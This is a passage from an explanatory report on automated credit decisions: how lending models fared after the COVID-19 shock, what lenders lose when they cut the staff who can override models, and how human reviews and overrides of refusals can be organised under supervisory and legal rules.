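All of this applies mainly to low-side overrides. Hardly anyone has measured whether officers are right when they refuse people a model would approve, so before allowing such a refusal, a lender should require a written reason at least as good as the one it requires for a low-side override.

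## How do automated lenders fare when the economy changes suddenly?

Jansen and colleagues found that software made better car loans than underwriters when the economy was stable. In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic closed businesses across the United States within weeks, and lenders had to decide on applications from people who might soon lose their jobs. Automated car lending seems to have lost ground to human underwriting after that, though the size of the change is very uncertain. Many online business lenders stopped lending.

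### Why a sound model can fail after a shock

A credit model bases its estimates on past loans. Suppose Ruth's lender set its cut-off at 640 because about 5% of past borrowers with that score defaulted, the most its managers would accept. A sudden recession then puts many people out of work, and 8% of new borrowers with that score will default. The software keeps approving them, because their files look just like those of earlier borrowers. This is an example of model risk, the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or used outside the conditions it was built for.

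If everyone's risk rises by a similar amount, the model still ranks applicants in the right order, and the lender can solve most of the problem by raising its cut-off to, say, 670. A shock that changes the order is harder to deal with. Suppose the bus company that employs Ruth has announced that it will close half its routes, while another applicant with the same score and income repairs ambulances for a hospital. The model gives them the same estimate, but an analyst who follows the local news would ask Ruth how safe her job is.

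A shock can also distort the data. During the pandemic, the US government sent households money and let many borrowers postpone their payments, and Khoei notes in *When Models Fail* that this temporarily raised credit scores. Lenders' models therefore received higher scores just as many borrowers' jobs became less secure.

An automated lender learns about its mistakes late. Someone who borrows in April will probably make the first few payments even if she loses her job in May. The lender has to wait until the following April to count all the defaults within 12 months, and three years to count those within 36 months. By the time it has enough results to retrain the model, the economy may have recovered. A model trained on loans from the crisis could then refuse people who would repay, and the lender couldn't learn this from its repayment records, which cover only the people it approved.

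Traditional statistical models can have this problem too. Hua Kiefer of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, and Tom Mayock of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte examined both these models and machine learning. According to regreport.info's *Paper implies ‘significant source of risk’ for lenders* (2020), they concluded that unstable models are a risk for any lender that relies heavily on them.

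### Car loans near the thresholds

Lenders choose which applications to automate, so a simple comparison of software with underwriters during the pandemic would partly measure that choice. Khoei instead compares similar borrowers on either side of the score thresholds at which automation jumps at Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies. The July 2025 version of *When Models Fail* studies 13,924 loans that the two companies made between January 2019 and September 2020, all to borrowers with scores within 20 points of a threshold. At Nissan, for example, borrowers with scores of 719 and 721 are barely different, but software is more likely to have underwritten the loan of the borrower with 721.

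Khoei compares loans just below and just above a score threshold where automation increases, and measures how the effect of automation on defaults changed after the pandemic began. Suppose software underwrites 20% of the loans just below the threshold and 40% of those just above it. After adjusting for the ordinary effect of a higher score, 3.0% of the first group default and 3.4% of the second. If nothing else changes at the threshold, the extra automation accounts for the 0.4-percentage-point difference. Automation rose by 20 percentage points, so the estimated effect of going from no automation to full automation is five times as large, or 2 percentage points.

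Before the pandemic, automated loans appeared to be 4.5 percentage points less likely to default within 36 months than loans underwritten by people. The gap then moved by 6.3 points, making automated loans 1.8 points more likely to default. That is a large difference compared with the average default rate of 2.9%.

Borrowers were still repaying the 2019 loans when the pandemic arrived, so it affected both groups of loans. But only the decisions on the later loans, whether made by software or an underwriter, could have taken it into account. The comparison is therefore a reasonable test of whether people adapted faster than the software. Khoei checked that borrowers' incomes and the loan terms didn't jump at the thresholds, and that the two kinds of loan had followed similar trends before the pandemic.

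But the study is a working paper on two lenders, and its estimate for the period before the pandemic, a 4.5-point advantage for the software, is hard to believe. Among those earlier loans, 5.3% of the ones underwritten by people defaulted, compared with 4.0% of the automated ones. The estimated advantage is more than three times that gap and larger than the average default rate for the whole sample. It also isn't statistically significant, since its 95% confidence interval runs from an advantage of about 16 points for the software to a disadvantage of about 7.

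The study therefore gives little evidence that software was better at these two lenders before the pandemic. The claim that it was 1.8 points worse afterwards is also weak, because that figure depends on the pre-pandemic estimate. The 6.3-point change is statistically significant but also imprecise, with a margin of error that extends from about 1 point to 11.

### What changed in the September version

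Khoei released another version in September 2025 with many more loans from the same two companies. It found no significant gap before the pandemic and a much larger change afterwards.

| | July 2025 version | September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Loans near the thresholds | 13,924 | 179,968 |
| Period | January 2019 to September 2020 | January 2018 to December 2022 |
| Average default rate within 36 months | 2.9% | 2.7% |
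| Effect of automation on defaults before the pandemic | −4.5 points, not significant | +1.6 points, not significant |
| Change after the pandemic began | +6.3 points | +14.3 points |

The larger sample makes the absence of an earlier gap more believable, and it fits what Jansen and colleagues found about simple, low-risk loans. However, the change of 14.3 percentage points is questionable because it is more than five times the average default rate. In this version, crossing a threshold raised the chance of automation by only 8.5 points before the pandemic and 5.6 points after it began, so the method multiplies any difference in defaults by roughly 12 in the first period and 18 in the second. The 14.3 points probably reflect a change of less than one point in the defaults recorded on either side of the thresholds, and a small disturbance there could have altered the result substantially.

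The estimate could be right, since it applies only to the minority of borrowers whose treatment depended on the threshold, but it doesn't measure the cost of automating a typical car loan.

A simpler comparison in the July version covers all 312,410 loans from lenders that used more than one method. Before the pandemic, the automated loans were 0.5 to 1.4 points less likely to default, depending on which other factors Khoei took into account. That advantage shrank by about half a point afterwards but didn't disappear. Khoei trusts this comparison less because lenders chose which loans to automate. Still, all three comparisons show a change in the same direction, and half a point is more believable than 14.

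Khoei's explanation also changed. In the July version, Khoei found no sign that lenders had made their loan terms more cautious. In the September version, Khoei found that automated loans had grown relative to those underwritten by people, in dollars and as a share of the car's value, and concluded that underwriters had tightened their standards while the software's stayed the same. On this account, the underwriters discounted inflated credit scores and expected layoffs in the industries the pandemic had hit.

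That is plausible, and lenders would hope for it from experienced staff. But the data don't include the underwriters' reasons, so nobody knows whether they considered layoffs. The September estimates of loan terms are also too large to take literally, because they imply that automated loans grew by nearly 70% relative to the others.

Interest rates also rose on automated loans relative to manual ones, which complicates the explanation. Khoei thinks lenders were charging for the risk that their models were wrong, and accepts that the higher rates may explain some of the extra defaults. A borrower who could afford $410 a month might not be able to afford $440. The higher rates could also have made up for part of the lenders' losses. Khoei measured defaults and not profit, so the study can't show how much the software's mistakes cost.

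### Lenders that had automated everything

The thresholds are at fairly high credit scores, so we can learn little from them about riskier borrowers. A summary of *When Models Fail* for the American Finance Association's 2026 meeting also compares whole companies. After the pandemic began, lenders that relied entirely on software did worse than those that also employed underwriters, and the software-only lenders passed part of the cost to borrowers through higher prices.

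The September version of *When Models Fail* uses data on about 4.5 million loans. Relative to mixed lenders, fully automated lenders saw the rate of default within 12 months of the loan rise by 1.2 percentage points, within 24 months by 1.9 and within 36 months by 2.6. Their interest rates rose by about 0.4 percentage points.

These numbers are more believable in size, but the two groups started with very different default rates. Before the pandemic, 8.3% of the mixed lenders' loans defaulted within 36 months, compared with 2.2% at the fully automated lenders. Default rates in the data then fell, presumably because of government payments and postponed debts. If they had fallen by 40% at every lender, the mixed lenders' rate would have dropped by 3.3 points and the automated lenders' by 0.9. This method would then show the automated lenders doing 2.4 points worse, even if their models had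 worked perfectly.

Khoei adjusts for borrowers' credit scores and incomes, which should remove some of this problem, but the problem could still account for much of the result. Low-score borrowers had the most room to improve, so it also affects the finding that the fully automated lenders did worst with them. The lenders' relative default rate within 12 months rose by a further 2.6 points for this group.

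Khoei found that mixed lenders had moved only about 2.6% of their loans from software to people. Their underwriters had little spare time, and new ones take a long time to hire and train. If the mixed lenders did cope better, it was probably because their existing underwriters changed how they made decisions, not because many more borrowers got a human decision.

Over the following three years, the gap between automated and manual loans near the thresholds narrowed again. Khoei attributes this to lenders updating their models with data from the pandemic. If so, the software's disadvantage was temporary, though a borrower who got an unaffordable loan in 2020 would have had to deal with it long after the models improved. Khoei also suggests that lenders had to wait for the CFPB to approve major underwriting changes, but cites no rule requiring this. The slow arrival of repayment data better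 explains the delay.

Other research on the pandemic has had mixed results. Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein, in *Did fintech loans default more during the Covid-19 pandemic?*, studied unsecured personal loans and found that a rating system using AI or machine learning and alternative data continued to perform well. In China, Bao and Huang found that late payments rose substantially on online lenders' loans but not on banks' loans. But Khoei points out that those borrowers had taken out their loans before the pandemic, so the result is weak evidence of who would have made better decisions once it had started.

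### The lenders that stopped

Automated lending can fail in ways other than approving too many people. In *Models behaving badly*, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) studied a website that connects small US businesses with dozens of online lenders. These lenders used statistical models to make quick decisions based on hard data such as credit scores and bank statements.

In March 2020, loan applications peaked at more than double their pre-pandemic level, and applicants' credit quality improved. But in the second half of the month, loan offers fell to less than a tenth of their peak, and many lenders stopped making offers on the site.

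The lenders hardly adjusted before they stopped lending. Ben-David and colleagues found that a business's exposure to the pandemic made only a marginal difference to the terms it was offered. In February, a restaurant about to lose most of its customers would probably have been offered much the same terms as a hardware shop that had equally good bank statements but might stay open and sell more. The lenders also didn't shift their lending towards applicants with better credit scores. They seem to have kept using their models as usual until they decided that the models no longer worked.

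The researchers had previously favoured another explanation, that the lenders ran out of money. Banks can lend from deposits, which tend to grow in a crisis. Online lenders borrow from other financial companies or sell their loans to investors. If existing borrowers stop paying, those loans lose value, the lender may break the conditions of its own borrowing, and investors may refuse to buy more. The lender then has to stop lending, however good its model is.

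Several findings in an earlier version, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz's *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021), support this explanation:

- A typical lender kept lending at its February level and then suddenly dropped to almost nothing.
- The lenders with the riskiest borrowers generally stopped first, as one would expect if their existing loans were the first to go bad.
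- More cautious lenders went on making offers to applicants whom less cautious lenders had turned down, so the applicants themselves can't have been the whole problem.
- An applicant's chance of an offer, which fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during March, fell by similar amounts for strong and weak applicants.

They also ruled out two simpler explanations. Lenders answered applications at least as quickly as before, so they hadn't been overwhelmed. Demand was still rising when offers began to fall, and the law creating the government's emergency loans wasn't enacted until 27 March.

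By 2025, Ben-David and colleagues were describing the collapse as "likely due to the heightened risk of model miscalibration". The same facts fit this explanation fairly well. A lender that still trusts its model raises prices or refuses the riskiest applicants, but one that has lost confidence in the whole model doesn't know whom to refuse, so it stops lending to everyone.

Failing models are the better explanation for the unchanged terms, and a lack of money for the order in which lenders stopped lending. Both probably contributed, and the failing models may have caused the lack of money, since an investor who can't tell how many shopkeepers will repay has good reason not to buy their loans.

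An experienced loan officer could have phoned the restaurant and the hardware shop to find out which was still open. But if the lender had no money, the officer would still have had to refuse the hardware shop, though perhaps more considerately. Bank lending to small businesses didn't fall noticeably in the same period, which Ben-David and colleagues partly attribute to banks' relationships with their borrowers and their use of soft information. Banks also had deposits to lend, so comparing them with automated lenders can't show how much their loan officers contributed.

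### Changing the rule or reviewing the case

When a shock affects thousands of applicants at once, a lender can respond faster by changing its cut-off score than by overriding individual decisions. A manager can raise the cut-off from 640 to 670 and apply it to every new application the same afternoon. If the lender receives 1,000 applications a day and each takes half an hour to review, it would need more than 60 underwriters to review them all, and the mixed car lenders' experience suggests that it couldn't hire them in time.

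After news of layoffs, a manager can raise the lender's cut-off, ask for larger down payments or limit the size of loans without waiting for the model to be retrained. Rebuilding the model may also be quick. Canals-Cerda (2026), in *Model Risk Under CECL*, used more than 20 years of car loan data to show that a lender can build and deploy new models quickly even for tens of millions of loans, and proposed ways to correct biased projections in uncertain times. That research concerns forecasts of a lender's losses, not decisions on applications, but the same approach might help with both. New models would still need some evidence about how borrowers behave in the new conditions.

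A higher cut-off treats everyone near it alike. In the earlier example, 92% of new borrowers with a score of 640 would repay even in the recession. Refusing everyone with a score between 640 and 669 would avoid some bad loans, but it would also turn away the ambulance mechanic if her score were 650. If 100 of the day's 1,000 applicants are in that range, six or seven underwriters could review them all and ask each one about their job. The lender could also refer applicants who work in the hardest-hit industries, whatever their score. Ruth's score of 705 would pass either cut-off, so an underwriter would ask her about the bus routes only if the lender referred applicants by industry.

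After a shock, lenders therefore need to be able both to change their rules and to override individual decisions, and they should generally change the rules first. The new rules limit the damage and determine which cases underwriters review, and the underwriters can then override decisions where the rules are too crude. A lender without underwriters can still change its cut-off, but it has nobody to find the good borrowers among those it now refuses.

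Someone also has to loosen the rule. Default rates on new car loans fell after the pandemic began, so a lender that refused half its usual customers in April 2020 would have turned away many people who would have repaid. The lender can set an expiry date when it introduces the rule, and keep lending to a small test sample of the people it would otherwise refuse.

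## What happens when a lender removes the staff who could override the model?

A lender can lose the ability to override its model while its written policy still says that staff may override any decision. Suppose Ruth's lender employs 12 analysts to decide referred applications. To save money, it widens the limits for automatic decisions, so fewer cases reach the analysts, and it doesn't replace those who leave. The last two move to another team and lose their access to the approval screen. When Ruth phones about her refusal, a customer service agent can only read out the reason in her letter. Two years later, the lender gives the power to reopen files to an employee who has never decided a loan.

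This sequence is a reconstruction. Some parts have happened at real lenders, some are supported by evidence from accountants, doctors and pilots, and some are only inference.

### From fewer referrals to no reviewers

If Ruth's lender refers 200 applications a day to analysts who earn $40 an hour and spend half an hour on each, the reviews cost $4,000 a day. Cutting referrals to 50 saves $3,000. The lender sees that saving in the next month's accounts, but the accounts never show which good borrowers it wrongly refused. The Chinese small-business lender that Chen and colleagues studied went further and stopped using loan officers to assess applications. Chen and colleagues link the change to an industry trend towards automated decisions, so it is an inference that the lender wanted to cut costs.

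That lender's experienced officers were also gone by the time it wanted officers again. A plausible guess is that the best ones usually leave first, since they can most easily find work elsewhere.

The claim that staff lose their authority and system access is also mostly inference. Anyone who can reverse a refusal could also approve a loan for a friend, so a security team has good reason to withdraw access that an employee hasn't used for months. A lender could lose its last reviewer this way without any manager deciding to end overrides.

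The launch of Apple Card provides better evidence that customers can end up with staff who can't explain or change a credit decision. Researchers have also studied how skills fade under automation, but mainly in other professions.

### A lender that stopped using loan officers, then hired new ones

The Chinese lender opened in Zhejiang in December 2015. Until 2020, its loan officers assessed each applicant's accounts and what they could learn about the applicant's reputation and business relationships. From 2021 to the middle of 2023, an AI system evaluated every application without human intervention.

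A cap on interest rates ended that arrangement. The model had managed risk partly by setting higher rates for riskier applicants, and the cap limited those rates. Suppose the lender needs to earn 10% on a one-year loan to cover its costs, and loses 60% of the loan if the borrower defaults. It would have to charge a shopkeeper with a 20% risk of default 27.5% interest, because it would expect to collect 22% of the loan in interest and lose 12% to default. With a 24% cap, the lender would expect to earn only 7.2%, so the model would reject her application.

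The real company had what Chen and colleagues call "an excessive rejection rate", which held back its growth, so it gave loan officers the final decision. An officer can't raise the shopkeeper's interest rate above the cap either, but might learn that her family will support her if business is bad. If that means her true risk is 15%, the lender can expect to earn 11.4% at the capped rate, and the loan is worth making.

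The lender had to rebuild its team in 2023 with new hires rather than the officers who had decided loans before 2021. The new officers did worse than usual when they knew little about a borrower's industry. The study measures only loans approved in 2024, so it is unknown whether the earlier officers would have done better.

This history is weak evidence that removing the officers was a mistake, but better evidence that a lender may need them again for reasons its model can't anticipate. The company operated without officers for about two and a half years and brought them back because the rules had changed. The complaint about "excessive" refusals was a commercial one, and many of the refused applicants may have been too risky to serve at the capped rate. On average, the returning officers' changes to the model's terms slightly reduced profit.

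It is also the closest documented case to a lender with nobody to override its model. The company's system assessed every application on its own, but the case isn't conclusive because a manager may still have had the power to reverse a result.

### Apple Card customers and the six-month wait

In August 2019 Apple and Goldman Sachs launched Apple Card, a credit card that people could apply for on an iPhone and start using within minutes. Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions and ran customer service. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He said a customer service agent couldn't explain the algorithm or the difference in limits.

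Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap between his credit limit and his wife's. "Hard to get to a human for a correction though," he wrote, according to PaymentsJournal.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a policy that made new customers wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms. Even an agent who agreed that a limit looked wrong could therefore have done little to help. Within days of the two public complaints, the bank reviewed both women's files again, raised their limits to match their husbands' and ended the waiting period.

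Goldman Sachs clearly had people who could review a credit limit quickly. When the regulator asked about customers who had complained, the bank could identify the factors behind each decision, such as income, debts and missed payments. Ordinary customers couldn't easily reach the people with that expertise. The entrepreneur said the agent failed to explain the result. The regulator made no such finding, but it did criticise the bank for a lack of transparency and for the wait.

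The regulator found no unlawful discrimination. In data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Many couples who had complained thought that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms, but the partners typically had different credit scores, and sometimes only one was named on the mortgage.

The bank may therefore have raised these women's limits to correct a mistake, or only to quiet public criticism, so the increases don't prove that the model was faulty. The bank had less reason to act quickly for customers who didn't have famous husbands.

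The Apple Card was new, so Goldman Sachs had no existing team of officers to dismiss. The regulator thought the bank had rushed the launch and seemed unprepared for customers who might be surprised by its model's decisions. In the previous year, the regulator's examiners had found other lenders giving staff too much discretion over applications, so letting Goldman's staff override the model without controls would have been a poor remedy.

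A separate, later federal case about the card concerned customer service and interest charges on Apple devices that buyers had expected to finance interest-free (Michigan Public, 2024).

### How judgement fades without practice

One of the closest parallels to a lender whose staff stop judging cases is an accounting firm described in a case study by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). They found that reliance on automation had made both the staff and the organisation complacent. Accountants paid less attention to their work, to maintaining their own competence and to checking the software's output. The researchers warn that workers and managers may both fail to notice that skills are disappearing.

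The loss became obvious at this firm when it stopped using software that accounted for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines that a business keeps for years. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the accountants couldn't do the task without it, which caused major problems for clients. This is only one firm, but a lender could plausibly discover a similar loss of skill when it asks its remaining staff to decide loans during a recession.

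The most discussed medical evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, covers 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors working without the AI. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

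The doctors may have lost some skill, but other explanations are possible. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths also didn't fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. Three months would be a surprisingly short time for experienced doctors to lose so much skill.

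*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that automation leaves pilots' manual control largely intact but weakens their ability to follow a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. A credit analyst's work consists almost entirely of judgment of this kind, so if the comparison holds, lending is more vulnerable to skill loss than flying.

Managers may let these skills fade even when they foresee it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation in which people and an automated checker look for errors together, and managers choose how much to spend on keeping the people skilled. Suppose Ruth's lender buys software that compares payslips with the income on the application. If the software catches 60% of wrong incomes and a trained analyst catches half of the rest, the analyst adds 20 percentage points. If a better version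 catches 96%, the same analyst adds only two points for the same salary, so the lender has less reason to employ the analyst.

Let *m* be the probability of missing an error while the checker works, *K* the amount of human skill and *G* the checker's precision. Gan and Gan's result depends on this condition:

∂²*m* / ∂*K* ∂*G* > 0

More skill always reduces *m*, but it does so by less as *G* rises. The condition doesn't hold for every tool, because some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable.

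In the paper's numerical illustration, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for one with the weakest checker. But its staff get no routine practice, and when the checker first fails they detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the other organisation. Retraining narrows the gap to 6 points within ten periods, but this comes too late for applicants refused in the first period.

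The unpractised staff would detect more errors, 50.6% of them, if the organisation let them raise false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5%. In lending this would be expensive. If 50 of 1,000 refusals were wrong, the reviewers would find about 25 of them instead of 11, but they would also reverse 190 sound refusals instead of about 48.

A promise to retrain staff doesn't solve the problem either. If training takes four periods to produce results and staff lose 10% of their skill each period, the lender must start with about 37% more skill than its minimum to avoid falling below it in the meantime.

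Lenders also have a weak incentive to preserve human skill because they bear only part of the harm from a mistaken refusal. If nobody catches the error in Ruth's file, the lender loses the profit on one loan and Ruth loses her pickup. In the model, an organisation that bears a small enough share of the harm spends nothing on human skill. In one example, that share is below about 6%, or about 3% when the checker's failures last longer.

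These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of a lender's workforce or any other. They are useful for explaining why sensible managers, without being complacent, might leave themselves without capable reviewers when the software is good and its failures seem rare.

Newcomers may never acquire the skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who use AI agents for a task may not develop the knowledge they would need to take over when the automation fails. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), junior recruiters, who judge applicants as loan officers do, worried about doing parts of their job without AI, and one said, "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT." Others had used AI to learn, so the effect probably depends on how people use it.

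Some regulators outside finance require recent practice. Gan and Gan report that an American nuclear reactor operator must normally work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. The European and American rules on reviewing loan refusals set no such minimum, so a reviewer could have full authority to reverse Ruth's refusal without having decided a loan for years.

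### What banks have announced

Several large banks announced or considered job cuts in 2026, but press reports of their plans don't identify loan officers or underwriters as the target. HSBC was considering the largest cuts, around 20,000 jobs, according to *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* (The Business Times). *Barclays CEO Calls AI 'The Icing on the Cake'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Standard Chartered plans to cut more than 7,000 corporate-function jobs. Barclays has already made some of its cuts, according to *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-fuelled push to lower costs* (The Straits Times, 2026). Nordea's cuts still depend on talks with unions, according to *Nordea to slash 1,500 jobs as AI impact grows* (Computer Weekly).

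| Bank | Size of the cut | Status when reported | Staff described |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | Around 20,000 jobs | Under consideration | Middle and back offices |
| Standard Chartered | More than 15% of corporate-function roles | Planned by 2030 | Corporate functions |
| Barclays | 5,000 jobs, about 5% of staff | About 1,000 cut in the first half of 2026, the rest due by the end of the year | About 60% in support functions, including developers |
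| Nordea | 1,500 jobs, about 5% of staff | Planned over two years, subject to union negotiations | General workforce |

Banks often place credit analysts in the middle office, which controls risk, so HSBC's planned cuts could include some of them. But it's unclear from these totals how many people who decide loans will lose their jobs. Eastern Eye's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it steps up use of AI* (2026) reports that HSBC also plans to cut its UK financial advisers by close to 70%, but their job is to advise wealthy clients, not to decide their loan applications.

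The cuts at Barclays could affect credit decisions indirectly. Cameron (2026), in *AI is coming for bankers*, quotes the bank as saying it needs "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive". At the German lenders described earlier, IT staff build the credit rules into the system, so a bank with too few of them could be slow to correct a bad rule. Barclays may avoid this if its remaining developers are more productive. IBTimes UK also reports that the number of employees per branch has fallen by around 10%. Some of the employees no longer in branches may have helped customers fill in forms, but the figure doesn't show how many.

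Chime, which American Banker describes as a digital lender, is closer to the subject. *The lessons Chime and Visa's layoffs have for banks* (Adams, 2026) reports that Chime cited AI when it laid off 10% of its workers in July 2026. The company-wide percentage still doesn't show whether any of those workers could override a credit decision.

A bank can also shrink a credit team without dismissing anyone. Crosman (2026) reports in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* that banks are freezing hiring in some areas as they deploy AI. In The Straits Times' *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold*, Debasish Patnaik of the consultancy McKinsey says banks are cutting their intakes of junior analysts by as much as two-thirds. He warns that "senior judgment cannot be manufactured laterally", meaning that it takes many years of training. Many of these analysts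 won't work in credit, but lenders would face the same problem if they stopped training underwriters.

Forecast job losses are much larger than the announced cuts. TechRadar's *Experts warn AI advances could lead to 200,000 banking jobs being cut* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate, covering 35 banks, that AI could put 200,000 European banking jobs at risk by 2030, with risk management and compliance among the areas affected.

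AI may not be the main cause of the cuts. Barclays's chief executive called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake". JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said companies may blame AI to cover up having hired too many people. The cause makes little difference to Ruth if the analyst who could have helped her has left.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia offers a parallel from customer service. In July 2025 it announced that an AI "voice bot" would replace 45 customer service jobs. Within weeks it reversed the decision and admitted an error, according to Information Age. The Finance Sector Union says in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. A lender that dismissed too many credit reviewers might not get such a clear warning, because its software would still process applications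 on time and many people who were wrongly refused would go elsewhere.

### The European Banking Authority's warning

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the European Union, has been meeting national authorities to make sure that people adequately oversee the work banks give to AI. Ruta Merkeviciute, its head of digital finance, discussed this in an interview that The Business Times published in May 2026, and said that if a bank uses AI for credit assessments, "these results should be checked with humans".

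She wants people to check a long chain of AI processes at several points, not only at the end. In Ruth's case, someone could check how the software reads payslips as well as the refusals it produces.

Her colleague Alain Otaegui accepts a high degree of automation for tasks such as fraud detection and identity checks, but said banks need "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". That allows for staff who monitor the system without approving each result. Neither official said how many reviewers a bank needs or how often they should handle cases. Their interview remarks aren't binding rules, but they suggest what supervisors may ask a bank that has cut its credit staff.

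Bank executives have also told the EBA that they need new talent to use AI tools, so automation might change the makeup of the credit team more than its size. But specialists who understand the software won't necessarily be able to judge whether a mechanic's bad month was unusual.

### When a lender owes a review and has no reviewer

If Ruth's German lender has already dismissed its analysts when she asks it to review its decision to refuse her credit, she still has a right to human intervention under European law. Neither the GDPR nor the consumer credit directive exempts a lender because it is short of staff.

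The lender could have a customer service agent open the applicant's file and click "confirm", but this would not meet the European guidelines because the agent has neither the authority nor the competence to change the decision. Running the application through the software again wouldn't count as human intervention. Paying an outside underwriter to review it would probably be lawful if the underwriter could reverse the refusal. The lender would have to find one quickly, since the GDPR normally gives it a month to respond.

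If the lender does nothing, Ruth can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Article 22. It also entitles people to compensation for damage that a breach causes. Compensation wouldn't get Ruth the original loan, but she might claim the extra interest on a more expensive one. She would have to show that the missing review had caused the loss. Her payslips would help, though the lender could argue that it might have refused her anyway.

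The lender also faces a risk over refusals nobody has contested. The exceptions for contracts and consent depend on safeguards that include human intervention. If the lender employs nobody who could intervene and has arranged no substitute, an authority could reasonably conclude that the exceptions don't apply. Since the EU's Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition, every refusal the software made during that time could then be unlawful. This is an inference from the law rather than from a decided lending case. The closest case is the Dutch fine against Uber over automated account deactivations.

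A bank can also come under Article 22, or the similar British safeguards, for the first time when it removes the staff who genuinely considered every application and lets software decide alone. It then owes applicants human intervention, which requires people like the staff it removed.

The AI Act will require competent overseers from December 2027, but Gan and Gan point out that it doesn't specify how an organisation should maintain that competence when AI does the routine work. A lender could therefore comply when it appoints a reviewer but no longer comply a few years later because the reviewer has had no cases to judge.

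Lenders face less legal risk in the United States, where most refused borrowers have no right to a human review. But a lender without analysts still needs someone who can establish the real reasons for each refusal. A large mortgage servicer will break Regulation X if it has nobody to evaluate a homeowner's valid appeal over a loan modification.

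## What does a lender need to keep overrides working?

Suppose Ruth's lender employs two reviewers so that somebody can reopen her file. They need a procedure that brings them the right cases and lets them change the result. The lender also needs ways to find mistakes that no applicant reports. Nobody seems to have tested a complete system like this, so its design has to rest on evidence about the parts, supervisors' guidance and some arithmetic.

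### From the refusal letter to a new decision

A review begins with the refusal letter. Ruth's should state that the lender recorded a monthly income of $1,950 and doesn't allow payments above 15% of income. It should also tell her how to ask for a review, which documents would help and when she will get an answer.

The lender then has to be able to receive what Ruth sends. A good form gives her room to explain in her own words which figure is wrong or what the lender missed, and lets her attach a photo of a payslip. Equifax's short list of complaint descriptions left little room for such detail. The lender should tell Ruth promptly if a document is missing, since a reviewer who discovers this three weeks later may just confirm the refusal.

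The lender assigns her case at random to a reviewer who had no part in the first decision. If the refusal was automated, the reviewer can't be someone who set the 15% limit. Random assignment also makes it harder for an employee to approve a loan for a friend.

The reviewer reads the application, the credit report and the payslips, then notes a provisional answer on whether Ruth can afford the loan before looking at the system's reasons. Two of her payslips show $3,900 and the third shows $1,950, an average of $3,250. Even if the reviewer includes the low month in the average, the payment is 12.6% of her income, which is within the limit.

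The reviewer should be able to approve a loan of this size without a countersignature. If only reversals needed a manager's signature, confirming a refusal would always be less work than reversing it. A manager can instead read a sample of decisions afterwards, including refusals that the reviewer confirmed.

For the same reason, reviewers should write down why they upheld or overrode each decision. In Ruth's case, the reviewer could explain in two sentences that the income figure came from a payslip that included two weeks of unpaid leave, and that two other payslips confirm her normal pay. The lender should give Ruth the same explanation when it tells her the outcome.

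### What supervisors expect of overrides

American bank examiners have long been wary of overrides. In its manual on credit card lending, with text from March 2007, the FDIC (2024) tells examiners to expect "considerable caution" with overrides from a bank whose scoring system predicts losses well. The FDIC considers a high volume of overrides equivalent to having no cut-off score, but accepts that overrides may rise temporarily for good business reasons, such as while staff learn to trust a new system.

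The warning is sound for a reviewer who looks at the same facts as the model and disagrees. It applies much less to Ruth's review, because the same manual notes that wrong data produces a wrong score. Her reviewer can correct the income and run the application again. Ruth then passes on both the score and the 15% rule, so approving her follows the model. The reviewer needs an override only when the corrected file still fails, as it would for the German customer with the severance payment. A lender that records corrections separately from overrides can explain its reversals to an examiner who thinks it reverses too many refusals.

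The FDIC also warns that overrides can compromise the checks on a model. Suppose a lender's cut-off is 640, and its model expects 8% of applicants with scores between 620 and 639 to default. Reviewers approve 100 of these applicants on strong evidence, and three default. An analyst who didn't know about the overrides might conclude that the cut-off was too strict. If the lender then lowered the cut-off to 620, it would also approve applicants without strong evidence. Lenders should mark overridden loans and leave them out when they test the model.

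US bank regulators loosened their guidance on models in 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April jointly with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced guidance from 2011. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

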